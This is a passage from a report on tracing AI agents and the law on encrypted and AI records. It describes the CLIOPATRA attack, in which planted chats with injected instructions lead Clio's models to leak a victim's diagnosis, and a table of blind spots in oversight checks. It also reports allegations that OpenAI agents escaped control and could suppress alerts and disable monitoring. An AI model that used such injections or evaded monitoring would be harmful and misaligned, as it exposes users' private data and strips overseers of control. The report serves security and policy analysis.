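In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers. Their hypothetical attacker knows someone's age, gender and one symptom and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker submits 49 chats that resemble the victim's, so that the system groups them with the victim's. They also contain instructions that make the models repeat the victim's details in the group's description. If the description becomes public, the attacker can read the diagnosis there.

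They mixed 100 invented medical chats, one at a time, with 1,000 real chats from a public collection, and ran the system with four families of models. An attacker who had to guess every time got 34% to 71% of the diseases right, depending on the models, compared with 22% when guessing without the descriptions. The next table shows the results when the attacker answered only if a description named a disease.

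| Models running the system | Victims whose disease the attacker named | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The attack succeeded less often as the number of chats grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked on 26% of victims among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure is only two of the 100 victims, though both answers were right. Anthropic would normally run the system on far more chats, so the risk to a randomly chosen user is probably small, but it could still be serious for someone with a determined enemy. In a separate test, the attack recovered secret API keys from 56 of 100 invented programming chats.

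Annamalai and colleagues ran the system's own privacy check on 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half got the highest privacy score. The model had treated age, gender and symptoms as harmless general facts, although together they were enough to identify the victim.

Differential privacy offers firmer protection. It adds calibrated randomness so that one person's data can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. A number called ε sets the limit, and the ε values of repeated releases add up, so designers can budget for cumulative leakage. With ε at 25, the share of right answers fell from 100% to 48% for Claude models. Yet that setting allows a factor of e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. A lower ε would protect people better but make the descriptions less useful,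 and the descriptions were already noticeably worse at weak settings.

### What each check would miss

Vendors could use four kinds of check to keep a search tool within its purpose.

| Check | Misuse it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public log of requests | A sudden rise in the number or breadth of searches | Searches the vendor never records, and false reasons for those it does |
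| Outside audit | Improper searches and weak procedures | Later changes, and attacks the auditors didn't consider |
| Attested software | A secret change to the program | New search terms, and a hidden purpose in an approved model |
| Fixed answer formats | An attempt to release whole conversations | Information spread over many small answers |

A public log can't show the text of a canary during an investigation, because the suspect might read it. The vendor could instead publish a commitment to each search term immediately and open it later. The vendor could still show different readers different versions of the log, or replace it with an older copy. Shiina and colleagues note that ordinary logs need outsiders to detect this, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare their copies.

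The audit of Anthropic's system shows how much an audit's findings depend on the auditors' assumptions about attackers. In August 2026 Anthropic began letting some outside researchers run studies with the system, and it published descriptions from the pilot. The company reported that its outside testers had been unable to identify any users or find a violation of its threat model, the list of attackers it expects. Annamalai and colleagues object that the tests left out an attacker who plants chats and then reads the published results. A researcher in the programme, or a friend of one, could do both. When Annamalai and colleagues reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it in general terms, questioned how practical the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Both may be right, since an attack that is impractical against most users can still break a promise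 to protect everyone.

Attestation doesn't cover search terms, which are usually data that the program loads later. A vendor could replace a scammer's code with a political slogan without changing the program's measurements. Levy and Robinson's second step would help by making the program reject any list of terms that didn't match a published value. It wouldn't expose a model like the one that secretly recognised faces, since the auditors would have approved that model.

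Fixed formats and attestation also offer no protection once an answer reaches the authority that asked for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that its separation of knowledge fails if the tracing authority gives a platform people's names in exchange for metadata, and that no technical design can prevent this. An inspector would therefore have to check the authority's records as well as the vendor's.

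## What courts have allowed and refused

Technical limits on a search tool achieve little if a government can order the company to remove them. Courts have spent about a decade deciding how far such orders can go in encrypted messaging. They began ruling on AI records much more recently, and most of those rulings concern people's conversations with chatbots rather than the actions of agents.

### Russia's demand for Telegram's keys

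In July 2017, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six phone numbers whose users it suspected of terrorism-related activities. All six users had turned on "secret chats", Telegram's optional end-to-end encryption. Telegram replied that it couldn't comply without building a backdoor that would weaken the encryption for everyone. One Moscow court fined the company, and another ordered internet providers to block the app.

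Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user in the city of Barnaul, challenged the order with 34 other people. Russian judges dismissed the case on the ground that the order didn't affect them. He then went to Strasbourg, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) became the leading European judgment on orders to decrypt. The question was whether Russian law violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The judges objected to three duties that the law placed on messaging companies:

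- **Storage.** Companies had to keep the contents of all messages for six months and data about them, such as who contacted whom, for a year. The judges held that storage interferes with privacy even if nobody looks at the data. Russia was responsible for the interference because its law required the storage.
- **Access.** Companies had to install equipment that let the security services reach the data directly. Russia said a court had to authorise each search, but officials didn't have to show the company any authorisation. The judges considered that step an important safeguard.
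- **Decryption.** The judges accepted that Telegram couldn't decrypt the secret chats of six people without weakening encryption for everyone. They found this duty disproportionate.

Russia argued that it wanted keys only for named suspects, and that attackers had used secret chats to coordinate a bombing in St Petersburg. The judges agreed that fighting terrorism was a legitimate aim and that encryption can make investigations harder. But they pointed to calls for other methods of investigation, several of which the European Information Society Institute had listed when it intervened in the case. These included examining seized phones and exploiting flaws in a suspect's software. The institute considered the expense of these methods an advantage, as critics of client-side scanning do.

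The decryption ruling has limits. Russia offered no evidence against the claim that a backdoor would affect everyone, and the judges hedged their technical findings with words such as "apparently". A government that could show a workable way to decrypt only one suspect's messages would have a better argument. The judges also declined to examine the encryption of Telegram's ordinary "cloud chats", because neither side had discussed it, so the judgment leaves open what a company must do with messages it can already read.

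Russia had left the Convention system in 2022, so the ruling probably changed little there. But the European Audiovisual Observatory, a body that tracks media law, calls it highly relevant to every remaining member country. Two days after the ruling, the same court found another Article 8 violation in a Slovenian case about retained communications data.

### WhatsApp's challenge in India

WhatsApp petitioned the Delhi High Court in May 2021 to strike down rule 4(2), India's requirement that large messaging services be able to identify a message's first sender. According to Supreme Today (2024), WhatsApp argues that the rule forces it to break end-to-end encryption, violates the privacy and free speech of hundreds of millions of Indians, and goes beyond the powers Parliament granted in the Information Technology Act. It also asked the court to rule out criminal liability for failing to comply.

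At a hearing in April 2024, WhatsApp's lawyer argued that the company would have to leave India if it was made to break its encryption (Outlook Business, *Will WhatsApp Shut Down In India?*). When the judges asked whether any other country had considered the issue, the lawyer answered that none had such a rule, "Not even in Brazil" (PTI, *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules*, 2024).

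The government replies that privacy is not an absolute right and that a foreign company can't claim constitutional rights that belong to people in India. It has also argued that if WhatsApp can't detect crime without breaking encryption, it should change its design. The point about foreign companies could matter to this petition, but an Indian user could still make the same privacy argument.

The court will probably start from *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 case in which nine Supreme Court judges recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Under that decision and a 2018 judgment that applied it to India's biometric identity system, a measure that limits privacy has to pass several tests:

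1. A law must authorise it.
2. It must serve a legitimate aim.
3. It must be a suitable way to achieve that aim.
4. No less intrusive measure may be equally effective.
5. The benefit must justify the harm to people's rights.

Catching people who incite lynchings is clearly a legitimate aim. WhatsApp's argument about the parent Act concerns the first test, but I expect the last two to be harder for the government to meet.

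Rule 4(2) requires officials to try less intrusive means before each order. But every message has to be traceable before any order is made, so the court also has to ask whether the whole system is necessary.

A smaller case suggests that Delhi judges take the effect on bystanders seriously. Police asked for the saved contacts of a WhatsApp user accused of sending hoax bomb threats to the petroleum ministry. Bar and Bench's *Delhi HC flags privacy concerns after police seek info on WhatsApp contacts* (2026) reports that the judge raised privacy concerns and asked for WhatsApp's response before deciding.

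In March 2024 the Supreme Court sent a batch of related petitions to the Delhi High Court, which scheduled the next hearing for that August. No judgment on rule 4(2) appears to have followed by early December 2026, and the rule has been in force throughout.

### Brazil's blocks on WhatsApp

Brazilian judges tried to make WhatsApp cooperate with investigations by blocking it. In May 2016, a judge in the state of Sergipe ordered phone companies to block the app, which about 100 million Brazilians used, nationwide for 72 hours because WhatsApp had not supplied messages for a drug-trafficking investigation. Another judge lifted the block after roughly a day. When a judge in Rio de Janeiro state ordered a new block that July, the president of the Supreme Court, Ricardo Lewandowski, suspended it within hours as disproportionate.

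Two political parties had meanwhile asked the Supreme Court, in the cases ADPF 403 and ADI 5527, whether judges may ever block a messaging service for disobeying an order, and whether they may punish a company for not supplying messages it can't read.

Justices Rosa Weber and Edson Fachin voted in May 2020, both concluding that the law doesn't allow a judge to make a company weaken end-to-end encryption or to punish it for refusing. Fachin acknowledged that encryption helps some criminals, but reasoned that the danger didn't justify reducing everyone's security. Justice Alexandre de Moraes then asked for more time, which suspended the case. Two votes are not a majority on the eleven-seat court, which doesn't appear to have finished the case since.

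The blocks were even less targeted than an order to decrypt, because they deprived 100 million people of a service to pressure one company over a few suspects.

### Apple's encrypted backups in Britain

Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups and can open them under a warrant. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys to most of their data on their own devices, so Apple can't open it. In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a "technical capability notice", a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to maintain the ability to help investigators. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports from court documents that the notice covered users worldwide. The notice required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable" and provide data under a warrant.

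Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought a separate claim. American officials also objected, and in August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped its demand for access to Americans' data. The British government then reportedly issued a second notice, limited to British users. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed. Apple has since returned to the tribunal to fight the second notice (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

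So far the judges have ruled only on secrecy. The government refused to confirm or deny that the notice existed, even though newspapers had reported on it for almost two years. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) rejected that position and confirmed the notice. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised briefings to the press, so confirming the notice would tell hostile actors little new. The judges agreed to keep its contents secret for now. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, say this is the first time a court has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes.

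Secrecy had also limited political scrutiny. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal in a letter that Britain had let Apple brief the American attorney general and vice-president but had barred the company from discussing the issue in further detail with Congress.

The judges expect to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful. Apple questions whether the Act can be used at all to regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice intrudes on Convention rights more than its aim requires. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes the government's argument that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home and "the online world is no different". The government adds that the notice simply requires Apple to maintain help it has given for years.

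The comparison with a house search fits the warrant but not the notice, because a warrant to search one house doesn't oblige a builder to keep a key to every house in the country. The British system does have a safeguard that Russia's lacked, because a senior judge must approve a technical capability notice before a minister can issue it, and opening someone's data takes a separate warrant. Limiting the notice to Britain also excludes foreign users, but the notice still affects every British customer who wants the feature.

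### Four tests that recur

The laws differ, but judges and lawyers in these cases keep returning to the same points:

- **Targeted or general.** Does the measure affect a named suspect, or everyone who uses the service?
- **Less intrusive means.** Could investigators get what they need in another way?
- **Independent authorisation.** Does someone outside the investigation approve it, and can the company see that approval?
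- **Uninvolved users.** Does the measure make other people less private or less secure?

Complying with the order in Telegram's case would have affected every user, even though the order named only six numbers. Courts therefore have to examine what the company must build as well as what the police ask for.

These tests don't always favour privacy. *K.U. v. Finland* (2008) concerned a sexual advertisement that someone had posted on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify who posted it. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect the boy and so had violated his right to private life under Article 8. In Europe, then, a state can breach Article 8 by making attribution impossible, at least for serious harm to a child. The case supports a legal route to an account holder's name, but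 not a requirement to make every message traceable.

### The ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* case

The largest dispute over AI records began in December 2023, when *The New York Times* filed a copyright suit against OpenAI for using its articles to train models and for reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. The newspaper wanted to see ChatGPT's answers to users, but OpenAI was deleting conversations at users' request.

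In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested deletion. The plaintiffs feared losing evidence, including chats from people who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many business customers, but it did not affect customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had no stored logs of theirs. The general duty ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

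The parties then disputed who could read the logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave only about 2,000 relevant conversations. It offered to search the sample itself and hand over just the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

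District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. He found that conversations that didn't reproduce an article could still be relevant, for instance to OpenAI's fair-use defence, and that removing identifying details and restricting who could see the logs gave users enough protection. He distinguished the logs from secret wiretaps because users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI. He also rejected the argument that a court must choose the least intrusive form of disclosure.

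*Podchasov* in Strasbourg and *Puttaswamy* in Delhi limit what governments can do to people's privacy, whereas the American judges were managing the exchange of evidence in a private lawsuit. The American case still matters to anyone designing an attribution system. Even if a vendor sincerely promises to delete its logs after 30 days, a court can make it keep nearly all users' logs for longer because of a dispute that has nothing to do with those users.

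### Warrants and records held by someone else

The dark-web case involved the first publicly known American warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. A judge signed the warrant, but no reported ruling tested whether the Constitution allows identifying an account by its text.

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but for decades American courts gave little protection to records that people had handed to a company. The Supreme Court applied this "third-party doctrine" to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). On a strict reading of the doctrine, a person who types a secret into a chatbot has given it to the vendor and can't object if the police collect it without a warrant.

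Later cases make that reading doubtful. In 2010, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that people keep an expectation of privacy in emails stored by a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained 12,898 location points from a suspect's phone, covering 127 days, without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they needed one, because the records revealed too much about the suspect's life and carrying a phone was hardly a free choice to share them. Prompts can be at least as revealing as location records, so there is a strong argument for requiring a warrant to obtain them, though an account holder's name is more like the records in *Miller*.

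The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds some protection by generally requiring a warrant for the contents of stored communications, though it allows a subpoena for basic subscriber details. Congress wrote it for email and remote storage, and courts have not settled how it applies when one party to the "communication" is the company's own model.

A vendor's policy can also affect its users' rights. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege didn't protect documents a defendant had prepared with Claude. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to government authorities, so the defendant couldn't reasonably expect the exchanges to stay confidential. Prosecutors may well make the same argument in Fourth Amendment cases, although the legal question there is different.

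A canary search raises a harder problem than a warrant for one account, because the police don't yet know whose records they want. The closest precedent concerns "geofence" warrants, which required Google to identify every phone near a crime scene at a certain time. In August 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Smith* that these warrants were unconstitutional, because Google had to search the records of 592 million users to find the few who had been nearby. The court still allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review a geofence warrant in *Chatrie v. United States*, and its decision would override the Fifth Circuit's.

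A canary search would still search thousands of uninvolved sessions, though the vendor could answer that it checks only the sessions active within four minutes and that a random code will match almost nobody by accident. A request for every session containing a common phrase would look much more like the searches the Fifth Circuit condemned.

### California's suit and a duty to monitor

None of these cases decides whether a vendor must watch for harmful agents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack comes closest. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in late September 2026, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of developing and testing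 advanced models without the "safeguards and monitoring" needed to protect the public.

California's two main legal claims are that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair business practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports several allegations that bear on tracing. OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It allegedly missed obvious signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

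OpenAI has responded that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. It points to the technical and independent reports it published, the affected organisations it notified and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has ruled on the claims.

A victory for California could make it risky for a company to test dangerous agents without watching them, or to withhold incident records from a regulator. It would matter much less for customers' sessions, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack were OpenAI's own. Requiring a vendor to monitor millions of customers would raise the problems of general surveillance that the European judges described.

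A narrower duty could come from cases in which a victim identifies the user. In a suit filed in April 2026, a stalking victim alleged that her stalker had used ChatGPT to produce long, authoritative-seeming documents about her and sent them to her family and clients. OpenAI said it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. A court could require a vendor to act on a victim's credible report without requiring it to scan everyone else.

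### How the designs would fare

The table gives this report's analysis of how the main designs fare under the four tests. No court has ruled on most of these designs, and the answers would vary by country.

| Design | Targeted or general | Less intrusive means | Independent authorisation | Uninvolved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message franking | One reported message | Few, if the recipient reports it | Recipient decides; a court could control release of a name | Their messages stay unreadable |
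| Vendor's stored output tags | One text, checked against all sessions | Ordinary evidence may identify the sender | Needed before disclosing an account | Exposed to guessed searches |
| Compulsory originator tracing | General, because every message must be traceable | User reports and device searches | A court or official approves each trace | All lose some anonymity |
| Escrowed pseudonyms | General registration, individual opening | Banning the pseudonym may be enough | Built in, if the escrow holders are independent | Must register, but stay unnamed |
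| Canary search of existing logs | One agent, but all sessions in a time window | Existing evidence may identify the account | Essential, and should cover the search terms | Software searches their sessions; some match wrongly |
| Compulsory scanning | General | User reports and targeted warrants | Usually covers the system, not each scan | Software checks everything they send |
| Order to add readable logs to a private AI service | General | Evidence from devices and other companies | A judge might approve the order | All lose the protection they chose |

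Franking does well because someone who lawfully has the message starts the process. Compulsory originator tracing and compulsory scanning do badly on the first and last tests, even when a judge approves every disclosure. A canary search falls in between, and a court's decision would probably depend on the details. A court could plausibly accept a judge-approved search for a random code in a four-minute window, but searching a month of logs for a common phrase would be close to a general warrant.

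### Why existing records are different

An AI vendor that already stores prompts in readable form can comply with a police warrant for one account by copying that account's prompts, without touching anyone else's sessions, changing its software or weakening any encryption. Telegram couldn't do this for secret chats, so the main argument against the decryption order in *Podchasov* doesn't apply to such a vendor.

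The arguments about storage and access still apply. If a vendor chooses to keep prompts for 30 days, the state hasn't imposed that storage, although data-protection law may limit it. If a European government required every vendor to keep all prompts for six months, the law would closely resemble Russia's, and even more so if it gave the police direct access.

Retaining only identities is easier to defend. In April 2024, the European Union's Court of Justice allowed France to require general retention of internet addresses so that investigators could identify people suspected of online copyright infringement. The court required the addresses to be kept strictly separate from other data, so that nobody could use them to build a detailed picture of a person's life. An AI vendor could similarly keep account identities separate from prompts. That would help investigators who already knew which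 account they wanted, but they would still need some record of the session to link the account to an agent's action.

The advantage of existing records also disappears if the vendor redesigns its service to stop keeping them. If a vendor moves to a system like Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where it can't read prompts and deletes them after answering, an order to start keeping readable copies would require it to weaken the service for all users. The vendor could make much the same argument as Telegram and Apple. A court might be less sympathetic if the vendor had removed its logs only after learning of an investigation, since destroying evidence is an offence in many countries.

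### The rulings that would settle most

The British hearing in 2027 should matter most for private AI services. If the tribunal decides that the government can stop a company from offering storage that the company itself can't open, a similar notice to an AI vendor would become easier to defend, provided the vendor falls under the Act. If the tribunal rules against the government, European governments would have more trouble demanding readable logs from a service built to avoid them. Much of the evidence may stay secret, which could make the reasoning hard to apply elsewhere.

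A Delhi judgment on rule 4(2) would address whether a government can justify making everyone traceable if it limits who may request a trace. The Brazilian Supreme Court could finally decide whether judges may punish a company for failing to hand over information it never had.

In the United States, the most useful ruling would be in a case where a defendant challenged a search of many users' prompts. The judge would have to decide whether people keep Fourth Amendment rights in what they tell a model, and whether checking every session in a time window counts as searching all of them. A ruling that only the matching session was searched would give canary searches a firm legal basis. If the judge decided that every session was searched, investigators might need probable cause for thousands of people they have no reason to suspect.
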